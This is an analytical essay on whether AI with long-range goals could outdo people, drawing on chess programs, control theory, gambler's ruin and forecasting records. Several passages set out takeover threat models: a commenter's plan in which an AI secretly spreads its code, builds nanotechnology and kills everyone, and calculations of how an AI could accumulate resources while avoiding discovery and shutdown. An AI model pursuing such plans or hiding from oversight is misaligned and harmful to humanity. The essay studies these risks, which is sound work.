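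One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that a company's raw records might contain some unused regularities. The chief executive of Amazon could perhaps read 1,000 pages a day of reports that other people have heavily condensed. An AI in the same job could take in the company's raw records, which the commenter roughly estimated would give it 30 million times as much information. It might notice customer habits, or chances for two divisions to cooperate, that the reports leave out.

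Barak doubts that leaders' main limitation is processing power. He could imagine an AI ten times better than himself at proving theorems, but was not at all sure that one would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president. The commenter's examples also included more effective advertising and pricing. A company can test these within weeks, so they are better evidence for a short-range advantage than for a long-range one.

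### Choosing routes that avoid the chaos

AI Impacts published a 12-bounce limit on predicting a pinball's path, but that limit doesn't apply to a player's score. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers, so they rarely need to predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

How hard an environment is to predict does not determine how well a planner can do in it. For example, a planner in a Markov decision process, the kind of model Jiang and colleagues used, might have two actions. One leads to states that nobody can predict even one step ahead, and the other always gives the largest possible reward. The best policy is to take the second action every time, and the planner can follow it without learning anything about the first.

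A strategist can also change a system so that it becomes easier to predict. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright without anyone having to forecast its motion. Similarly, a government can't know which hurricanes will strike its coast thirty years from now, but it can stop subsidising insurance for seaside houses today, so that fewer people live in the storms' path. This long-range strategy requires only the forecast that hurricanes will continue to hit the same stretches of coast.

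An AI adviser could help in the same way. Someone worried about pandemics could ask it for preparations that would help whenever one came, but would gain little by asking when the next one would come.

One reply is that routes of this kind tend to be simple, so people can follow them too. Barak thinks simple rules cope better with noise. In the comments, he said an earlier draft of the essay had cited the long survival of simple species such as cockroaches and crocodiles, but Edelman didn't like the example. The insurance policy fits this view because it is easy to understand and its main obstacle is political. Even when a simple plan is hard to find, people may be able to use it once an AI has found it. Barak and Edelman note that humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, which universities now teach to undergraduates.

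An opponent in a war or a market can also deliberately make things unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random will, on average, win, draw and lose a third of the rounds each, however good the other player is. Randomness offers less protection in games like chess, where a player who moves at random quickly loses.

The argument holds up well where the difficulty comes from nature, because unpredictability there doesn't prevent good long-range strategy. It is less convincing for contests in which the other side can choose how much chaos there will be. In either case, it doesn't show that long-horizon AI would have an obvious lead over people whose AI advisers can find the same routes.

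### Good positions in place of foresight

Chess programs show how a player can pursue a distant goal while looking only a short way ahead. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, there are roughly 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each player. Many games last far longer than that, so no program can follow every line to the end. It searches some way ahead and scores each position it reaches.

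Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose the move it rated most likely to lead to a win. Such a program scores a position by estimating how likely the player is to win from there. An accurate score reflects how similar positions tend to turn out, so the program can use it without examining all the moves that might follow. Some later programs use a neural network that developers train to score a position immediately, about as accurately as a deeper search would.

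An AI strategist in politics or business could work in a similar way. It could look for the position that would be best to hold at the end of this year, whatever happened afterwards, instead of trying to foresee the next ten years. For example, having money in reserve and few enemies is useful in a wide range of futures.

But a strategist has to know how much each advantage is worth. Chess developers can learn this from millions of finished games played under the same rules. There have been far fewer struggles between great powers, and the rules keep changing, so a system that learned from twentieth-century history might badly misjudge positions in the twenty-first.

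If a good position consists of things people can see, such as cash or market share, then people with AI advisers can aim for it too, as Barak and Edelman already accept. An AI would have a distinctive advantage only if it could reliably judge positions for reasons nobody else could check. For example, it might prefer one alliance to another and be proved right twenty years later. This is close to the superhuman intuition that Barak and Edelman doubt. The chess analogy does show that long-range success need not depend on long-range prediction, but nobody yet knows whether any system could learn to judge world affairs as well as programs judge chess positions.

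### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

People who believe superhuman strategy is possible may be unable to say what it would look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives a reason for this in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any given position. He still expects Kasparov to win. Likewise, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can be confident that a local friend will get them to the airport without knowing which way the friend will turn at any junction.

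Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and on each turn you assign a probability to each of its possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each one 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would then give the same probabilities to either program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

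When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage you missed, but when RandomBlue makes one, it is probably a blunder. Arbital's companion entry, *Vinge's Principle*, gives the general lesson that as people grow more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer of the game's result and less sure of the program's next move.

According to Arbital, the reasoning may fail in very simple, closed domains, because people may already know the best way to play, as many do in noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky (2015) adds in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a system that is impossible to anticipate in one domain can be easy to anticipate in another. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't tip the board over.

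It follows that failing to think of a winning strategy is weak evidence that there isn't one. But the argument applies to players that people already have reason to think are stronger. As a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed, people expect Kasparov to win because of his record. No AI has a record of success with strategies that take decades. If Kasparov and Mr. G were buying lottery tickets instead of playing chess, Kasparov's intelligence wouldn't help him, and Yudkowsky's argument can't show whether world affairs are more like chess or a lottery. The friend driving to the airport also depends on being able to turn round at a closed road, and this kind of repeated correction is central to the case for short-range superiority.

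It might even be impossible to establish a track record in some fields. Friedman and Zeckhauser, writing about foreign policy, cite the scholar Richard Betts's worry that "strategy is an illusion", because there may be no objective way to tell which choices are more defensible. They are less pessimistic, and think careful reasoning can at least reduce a complicated dispute to the main assumptions behind each option. But if Betts's worry were justified, people might be unable to recognise a superhuman strategist even after watching one for decades. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who demands to see the winning moves in advance, but it is not an independent reason to think superhuman long-range strategy exists.

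### Staying one step ahead

Even if there is a low limit on long-range skill, a small lead might be enough. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a player often needs to be only one step ahead of an adversary to win the whole prize. An army that could forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might gain a great deal. An investor with only slightly better price forecasts could make large, highly leveraged bets on them.

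Suppose one army can forecast the weather six days ahead, its enemy can forecast only five, and an invasion by sea needs a calm day. On Monday the first army learns that Sunday will be calm and starts loading its ships. The defenders don't find out until Tuesday, so they have one less day to prepare.

Chaos makes it very hard to forecast far ahead, but a rival can still gain a small lead fairly easily. If forecast errors double every two days, an army can forecast one extra day ahead by cutting its measurement errors by about 29%. To gain two extra weeks, it would have to make them 128 times smaller, because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision.

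However, a lead that is easy to gain is also easy to copy, and the defenders could catch up by improving their own measurements by the same 29%. People can also check a six-day weather forecast within a week, so short-horizon AI should be very good at producing such forecasts. In the contest that Barak and Edelman describe, people would have that AI too. An AI with distant aims would need a lead in something that short-horizon systems couldn't provide.

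Luck also matters. If a better forecast raises an army's chance of victory from 50% to 55%, the army will still lose 45% of the time, even if the prize is valuable. A single step decides a contest only when the two sides are otherwise closely matched and chance plays little part.

The argument nevertheless exposes a weakness in Barak and Edelman's case. It isn't enough for them to show that the gap between long-horizon AI and AI-assisted people would be small, because even a small gap can be dangerous when the winner takes everything. An AI with a 55% chance of winning would have little reason to risk everything on one attempt, but those odds would be far more useful if it could survive its defeats and keep trying.

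## The case that short-range superiority, repeated, is enough

Some of Barak and Edelman's critics accept that foresight fades but don't think this makes anyone safer. They argue that an AI with a distant aim doesn't have to foresee how it will get there. It can win one contest, see where that leaves it, and go on to the next. The short-range superiority that Barak and Edelman expect would then be enough to overpower people.

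### Short plans for large aims

One commenter on the essay, trying to reason as Yudkowsky would, argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in complex long-term plans would instead make short, simple plans in fields where it was strong. In the commenter's example, the AI uses superior engineering skill to break into computer networks and secretly run its own code on as many machines as possible, which the commenter marks as the point of no return. The AI then designs nanotechnology, recruits people skilled and gullible enough to build it, and kills everyone once it can run without human infrastructure. The commenter also thought an AI chief executive would do better to invent immortality and use it to buy the world than to scrutinise performance figures.

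These plans need no forecasts of elections or markets, and an intruder usually knows quickly whether a break-in has worked. But the plans have several stages, and a plan with six stages, each with an 80% chance of success, would work only about 26% of the time. The plans also depend on inventions that nobody has made. Barak and Edelman would answer that the people under attack will have equally good tools.

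*The Scale Problem in AI* raises the possibility that an AI trained only on 15-minute stretches of activity could do enough damage with "15 minutes of charisma". It also suggests that many of the threats AI poses to humanity's survival probably do require long-term planning, although an AI might copy such plans from human behaviour and writing.

### Thinking briefly about distant questions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the essay with Barak and Edelman, doubted that long-range planning is a separate skill. He thinks most planning, including "3d chess", is short-horizon behaviour applied to long-horizon questions. For example, a couple might spend an afternoon deciding how to save for a retirement thirty years away. Their task horizon is an afternoon, and their goal horizon is thirty years. If Christiano is right, an AI that reasons far better than people over an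 afternoon might also make better retirement plans.

Christiano left open how much of the work behind a plan, such as forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply, happens over longer horizons. Feedback would still be slow, since the couple won't know for decades whether they chose the right investments. Christiano's remark is a good reply to the claim that developers can't train AI for long-range work, since they can train it on the short pieces of reasoning involved. It doesn't answer the argument from chaos, because even an afternoon of flawless thought can't extend the prediction horizon.

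Developers might also be able to use quick feedback on questions that take a long time to resolve. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun considers someone who wants to know in August who will win an election in November. They ask the AI to predict the answer it will give in September, which will itself be a prediction of its October forecast of the result. Each month they score the previous answer against the new one, and in November they score the October answer against the real result. In theory, the AI does best by forecasting the election honestly throughout. If it could foresee a mistake in its September answer, it would have a reason not to make that mistake when September came.

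Some errors build up along the chain. If an AI knows too little about elections, that weakness affects the chain once, but if it expects its next answer to be too optimistic, it adds a distortion at every link. Depending on the scoring rule, this bias can grow linearly or exponentially with the number of links, although training should reduce it. The method could help an AI use everything it knows in August, but it can't reveal anything still unknowable then. Arun adds that problems become much harder to handle if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts, as a strategist would.

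### Replanning

A strategist's great advantage over a forecaster is that it can change course. Replanning means planning a short way ahead, taking the first step, observing the result and planning again. In the comments, Barak predicted that a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by dividing the journey into many short drives. The car's software can't predict in New York which lane will be closed in Denver three days later, but it can replan when the car gets there.

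Barak was arguing that AI working alone for long periods would still make progress people could follow. The example also shows that a system can reach a distant goal without much foresight.

Another commenter imagined an AI with two short-term goals, to write a plan that would maximize a company's long-term profit and to carry out the plan's first step. If the AI repeats this cycle indefinitely, it behaves as if it were pursuing long-term profit. The commenter suspected that people work in much the same way.

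Edelman thought such a system was closer to long-term AI than to short-term AI. That seems right by Barak and Edelman's definition of a goal, since the pursuit of long-term profit is the simplest explanation of what the system does. But this makes the two kinds of AI harder to separate. If running short-term AI in a loop can produce long-term AI, developers who build only short-term AI may still be supplying most of what it takes to build long-term AI.

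### How far ahead a replanning system must look

Engineers call one form of replanning "model predictive control" and use it in robots, power systems and vehicles. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, worked out how much a controller of this kind loses by seeing only k steps ahead. The system they study follows the rule

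next state = A × current state + B × action + disturbance

where A describes how the system moves on its own and B describes the effect of the controller's action. Both can change over time. At each step the controller receives exact predictions of A, B, the disturbances and the costs for the next k steps. It finds the cheapest k-step plan, takes the first action and starts again.

Lin and colleagues compare the controller's total cost over T steps with that of an ideal planner who knows the whole future from the start. For bounded disturbances and a large enough k, the extra cost is at most roughly proportional to

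rᵏ × T

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the system. If r is 0.5, each additional step of lookahead halves this bound. A task ten times as long needs only about 3.3 more steps of lookahead to keep the bound the same. In the error-growth formula, the logarithm meant that much better measurements bought only slightly longer forecasts. Here it means that much longer tasks require only slightly longer forecasts.

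The result holds because events in the distant future have very little effect on the best action now. Suppose a skipper wants to keep a motorboat beside a buoy. The penalty at each step is the square of the boat's distance from the buoy plus the square of the correction made with the motor. The boat starts beside the buoy, and the skipper knows exactly when a gust will push it one metre away. The best immediate correction, against the direction of the gust, is as follows.

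| When the gust comes | Best correction now |
|---|---|
| During this step | 62 cm |
| 1 step later | 24 cm |
| 2 steps later | 9 cm |
| 3 steps later | 3.4 cm |
| 5 steps later | 0.5 cm |
| 10 steps later | 0.004 cm |

A skipper who could see only five steps ahead would therefore do almost as well as one who could see every future gust.

The boat is an easy case because its errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose instead that any distance from the buoy grew fivefold at each step. The best correction for a future gust would then shrink even faster, by slightly more than a factor of five for each additional step before the gust. The effect of a push made now would also grow fivefold at each step, so a tiny push would be enough to offset a distant gust. Exponential error growth alone therefore doesn't make replanning fail.

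The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. It requires exact predictions within the window, costs that rise smoothly as the system moves away from its target, and no limits on the controller's actions. The system must also be controllable, meaning that some finite series of actions can take it from any state to any other. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later relaxed several of these conditions. Its bounds still require controllability, but they allow for errors in the predictions, and they also cover nonlinear systems and limits on action if the errors are small enough.

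This requirement rules out irreversible mistakes. A driver who can see only 200 metres ahead can follow every bend in a road, but may miss the last exit before a long tunnel. A company that sells its most important patent may be unable to buy it back. Planners have to foresee the consequences of such choices. They also have to look further ahead when late changes are expensive. A country that will need another nuclear power station in ten years can't wait until the ninth year to start building it.

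### How much feedback an unstable system needs

The data-rate theorem gives the number of bits of information a controller needs if errors keep growing. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

In the simplified pinball game, each bounce multiplies errors by about five. Suppose the player can now measure the ball's position after every bounce and nudge it back on course. If the player knows the position to within a 1 mm interval before a bounce, the interval is about 5 mm wide afterwards. To narrow it to 1 mm again, the player must find out which of five equally likely fifths contains the ball, which takes log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits of information.

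With less information than that, the errors grow. Two bits can distinguish only four parts of the interval, so the uncertainty grows by 25% with each bounce and is about nine times as large after ten bounces. The uncertainty shrinks with three bits, which can distinguish eight parts.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general rule for linear systems. The smallest sufficient rate is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the unstable parts of the system grow. Suppose that at each step one part of a system grows fivefold, a second doubles and a third halves. The controller needs log₂(5) + log₂(2), or about 3.3 bits per step. The third part needs none because it shrinks on its own. The paper credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to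 Nair and Evans, among others.

Feedback lets a player spread the measurement over time. To predict 12 bounces in advance, a player needs about 28 extra bits of precision (12 × 2.3) in the first measurement, which is the difference between measuring to within 2.4 cm and to within an atom's width. A player with feedback needs the same 28 bits in total, but can collect 2.3 per bounce with an ordinary camera. Predicting a thousand bounces would take about 700 extra decimal places in the first measurement, which is physically impossible, but a player with feedback could repeat the same easy measurement a thousand times. The 12-bounce limit applies only to someone who can't intervene once the ball is moving.

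### The power to act

Both results assume that the controller can act effectively on what it knows. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by requiring a feedback rule that would stabilise the system if the controller could see its state perfectly. If no such rule exists, better information about the state won't make the system stable.

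Real controllers also have limited strength. Suppose the player's strongest nudge moves the ball by 1 cm. If the ball is 0.2 cm off course, the next bounce increases the error to 1 cm, which the player can cancel. If it starts 0.3 cm off course, the bounce increases the error to 1.5 cm and the nudge reduces it to 0.5 cm. The error then grows to 1.5 cm after the second bounce and nudge, and to 6.5 cm after the third. Once the error passes 0.25 cm, the player can never bring the ball back under control, even with perfect eyesight.

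Ignorance of how a system works can have a similar effect. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how to control a system whose behaviour is known only approximately. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error by an unpredictable number between 3 and 7, and the player has to choose each nudge before the bounce. If the ball is exactly 1 mm off course, the best choice is a nudge of 5 mm in the opposite direction, but this may still leave an error of 2 mm. Errors can therefore double at every bounce even if the player measures them perfectly. Governments have the same problem when they choose a tax rate or an interest rate long before its effects appear.

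An AI trying to steer politics would probably have plenty of information, since news and economic data supply far more than a few bits a day. At first it would mainly lack power. It might know exactly which law it wanted a parliament to pass but control none of the votes. Neither result includes an opponent who observes the controller's actions and tries to counter them. The results show convincingly that a planner with enough control can reach distant goals without predicting far ahead, but not how an AI would get that control.

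### Gathering resources

The commenter who imagined the profit-seeking loop suggested that an AI that can't foresee which plan will work should accumulate money and power, which are useful for almost any aim. People might not be alarmed, since companies do this all the time. With enough resources, the AI might be able to overpower humanity even if its long-term planning were no better than a person's, or perhaps worse.

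Suppose ten futures are equally likely. Preparing for one of them is worth 10 units if it happens and nothing otherwise, while money is worth 2 units in all of them. A planner who can't tell which future is coming expects 1 unit from specialised preparation and 2 from money. If the planner could pick the right future 30% of the time, specialised preparation would be worth 3 units on average, more than money. Poor foresight can therefore make gathering resources more attractive.

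Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to take over in this way than people with short-horizon AI, since world domination might serve those people's long-term goals just as well. The commenter agreed that such people could plausibly succeed, but considered that a problem of human misuse rather than AI misalignment. Edelman replied that the same defences, such as coordination and mutually assured destruction, could work against both, as long as the AI wasn't significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries.

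Edelman's reply seems right but incomplete. The argument explains why an AI with little foresight would seek power, but companies and governments seek power too. To end up with more power than they have, the AI needs some advantage in competing for resources.

### How a small edge accumulates

That advantage could be very small. Gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability, shows why. Two contestants hold 100 units between them. In each round they stake one unit each, the winner takes both, and they continue until one of them has nothing. If a contestant starts with n units, the chance of final victory is

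(1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s¹⁰⁰)

where s is the chance of losing a round divided by the chance of winning it. The formula follows from the fact that s raised to the power of the contestant's holding stays the same on average from one round to the next. It starts at sⁿ and must end at s¹⁰⁰ if the contestant wins or at 1 if the contestant loses, which fixes the chance of each.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of final victory, starting with 50 units | Chance of final victory, starting with 5 units |
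|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 88% | 18% |
| 52% | 98% | 33% |
| 55% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If two contestants start with equal resources, one with a 52% chance of winning each round is almost certain to win in the end, though someone watching the first twenty rounds would probably not notice the edge. A contestant who starts with only 5 of the 100 units is more likely to lose than to win, but the same edge raises the chance of victory from 5% to about 33%.

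These figures are a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument. Even with no advantage in long-range strategy, an AI could use a slight advantage in short contests many times, without knowing in advance which contests it would win.

### Where the calculation can fail

The table assumes that the rounds are independent. At the opposite extreme, a single hidden factor might decide them all. If there were a 52% chance that an AI's methods worked against its rival's defences every time, and a 48% chance that they never did, its chance of final victory would be just 52%.

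The contestants must also be able to survive their losses. If they start with 50 units each and stake 10 units a round instead of one, a contestant with a 52% chance of winning each round has only about a 60% chance of winning overall. If they stake everything on one round, that chance falls to 52%. A trader can lose thousands of small bets and still come out ahead, but someone who attempts a coup may not get a second chance.

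Discovery is a particular danger for an AI acting against people's wishes. Suppose every lost round carries a 1% chance that people find out what the AI is doing and shut it down for good. From an equal start, its chance of victory falls from 98% to about 4%. Even a 0.1% risk per lost round lowers it to about 59%. An AI could avoid much of this risk by competing legally, as a successful trading firm does, but then its rivals would be able to see it gathering resources.

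The winner must also be able to keep what it wins. Rivals often unite against a leader. If this cut the AI's chance of winning a round from 52% to 45% whenever it held 60 units or more, its chance of final victory, starting from 50 units, would be only about 8%. Winning might instead make later rounds easier, for example if the AI spent its gains on more computers. Its edge would then grow, and its chances would be higher than the table shows.

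The edge also has to last until the contest is decided. If each side starts with 50 units and the stronger side has a 52% chance of winning each round, the contest takes about 1,200 rounds on average. That is about 50 days at one round an hour, but about a century at one round a month. Small edges therefore accumulate much faster in trading or hacking than in diplomacy.

If rivals acquire the same tools, each round becomes a fair bet, and a contestant's holding stays the same on average. Since each contestant must end with either all 100 units or none, its chance of winning equals its current share of the resources. An AI with 5 units would win 5% of the time. That would still be an alarming risk if humanity's survival were at stake, but the AI's intelligence would no longer add to it.

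The AI keeps its earlier gains if rivals catch up partway through. Its chance of winning the contest then equals the share of units it holds. An AI with a 52% chance of winning each round gains an average of 0.04 units a round. Suppose rivals take six months to copy its methods. At one round a month, an AI that started with 50 units would have gained about a quarter of a unit by then, and its chance of winning the contest would have barely changed. At ten rounds a day, it would probably have won the contest already.

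## How fast does forecasting skill fade?

If Barak and Edelman are right, a strong forecaster's lead over a weak one should disappear within a time that is short compared with the years a strategist plans for. Forecasters score their predictions, so their records provide direct evidence on this. Weather forecasting has the longest and best records.

### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. The estimate is usually credited to Lorenz, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the global atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave the two-week limit.

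In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think that better instruments could never remove the limit. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms as wide as a continent, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones, which therefore become unpredictable much sooner. Finer instruments pick up smaller motions, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last, whereas under the error-growth formula each would add the same number of days. If the first improvement adds four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, the total gain never reaches eight days.

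Later estimates are somewhat longer. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. One study that Vonich and Hakim review found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In more detailed simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting points preserves some skill until about day 23.

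In practice, weather forecasts have approached these limits slowly. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet reported in a 2015 *Nature* review that forecasts had gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was roughly as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson also describe the improvement as linear. They guess that computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder, as one would expect if the horizon depends on a logarithm.

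### What AI has added

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing power.

AI models have not moved the horizon very far, though. One common score compares the predicted departures from normal weather with the real ones. It ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the minimum useful score. An AI model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather did so for 9.3. Both figures are close to the ten-day mark after which, according to Heninger and Johnson, physics-based simulations do worse than the climate record.

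Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which advance the forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously, its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Their explanation is that coarse training data leave out the fast, small motions through which errors spread to the large ones, while the AI still learns the average effect of those motions. They tested this on a simplified chaotic system with slow and fast parts. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in an AI trained only on the slow parts than in the system itself.

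So forecasters have some control over how fast errors grow. Leaving out the details can sometimes slow the growth of errors in the rest of the forecast, which gives some support to Kosoy's idea of planning the slow processes first.

The success of these models also undermines an earlier claim that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that the forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn general rules for how weather develops. The limit on one method did not apply to another, which is a reason for caution about inferring a ceiling on long-range strategy from the record of human strategists.

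But we can't use AI models to determine how far ahead the weather can be forecast. They don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described in 1969, so they might make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. They also do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and a long-range strategist would particularly want warning of those events.

Past two weeks, results depend heavily on what the model tries to predict. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year each. The models did very well up to about 15 days, but in longer runs some became numerically unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons. A model that stays stable can produce realistic weather for next March, but this is different from predicting the weather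 that will actually occur.

The model in *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere, from two weeks to two months ahead. It performs about as well as the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports similar skill from a model that was trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and forecasts the distant date in one step.

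Another AI tool corrects existing forecasts of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves slowly around the tropics. The oscillation is difficult to predict three to four weeks ahead, even with the best models. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports that the tool extends useful forecasts by two to eight days.

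These gains would matter to a farmer or an electricity company. They come from predicting things that change more slowly, and they still disappear within a couple of months.

### A month of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit most directly. They asked whether an AI model could forecast much further ahead if it started from a better description of the atmosphere.

The researchers used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and a standard reconstruction of past weather. They first ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had happened. GraphCast's design lets a computer calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, so they could adjust those numbers slightly and rerun the forecast. After up to 100 rounds, they extended the forecast by three days and repeated the process. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each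 day of 2020, none of which were in GraphCast's training data.

Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the original starting states, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the process to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill until day 33. Their error at day 15 was about the same as that of an ordinary GraphCast forecast at day 5. On average, the adjustments were no larger than typical errors in measuring the atmosphere.

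Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the following month's weather to choose the starting state. This is like filming a game of pinball and then searching for a starting position, within the camera's margin of error, from which a simulation reproduces the film. The search would show that such a position exists, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the next game.

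The adjusted starting state may also be wrong in a way that happens to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes, just as a shooter whose sights point left can hit the target by aiming right. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to another model, but most of it doesn't. (Pangu-Weather could also use only part of the adjusted information.)

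The follow-up gives less support to the claim of a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and fitted a small correction to GraphCast separately for each of 36 ten-day periods. This cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. Because the two adjustments reduce the error by nearly the same amount, we can't tell from the reduction whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

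Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The benefit to GraphCast from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

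The work is a good reason not to treat two weeks as a fixed limit, and it suggests that better starting data could noticeably improve forecasts. Even if the atmosphere were predictable for a month, the weather would still fit Barak and Edelman's account, because a strategist planning for next year's weather would gain little from a limit of 33 days rather than 14.

### Experts on world affairs

The records for politics and economics are much thinner. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting and scoring their predictions. The resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers 284 experts and roughly two decades of forecasts.

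Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that these experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and Gardner also saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. This is close to what Barak and Edelman would expect, except that the horizon is years rather than days.

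In the same study, simple rules that extended recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. This result fits Barak and Edelman's picture less well. Tetlock's experts often did worse than the baseline in the cartoon graph, because they told detailed stories about the future when a trend line would have been more accurate. Many clever people seem to lack the skill of knowing when to fall back on the baseline.

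Tetlock and colleagues returned to the question in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which change slowly and so are easier to predict far ahead. Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than experts in other fields did, but they predicted border changes no better. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

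One plausible reason for the difference is that a country usually needs many years to build a bomb, and a specialist can watch the reactors and enrichment plants appear. Borders, by contrast, tend to move when a state suddenly breaks up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. The finding is evidence against the idea that expertise stops helping after a few years in every subject. But the evidence is modest, because so few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any 25-year period that a handful of cases can decide the result. The specialists' advantage also came from knowledge that people with AI advisers could look up.

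### AI against professional forecasters

AI forecasters improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win a coming election. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, Astral Codex Ten reports. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August an AI led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, AFP reported.

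Metaculus's FutureEval offers a more controlled comparison by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question in each season, where zero means that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
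| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side. Even so, the bots had closed most of the 20-point gap of a year before. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

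ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar evidence. In July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

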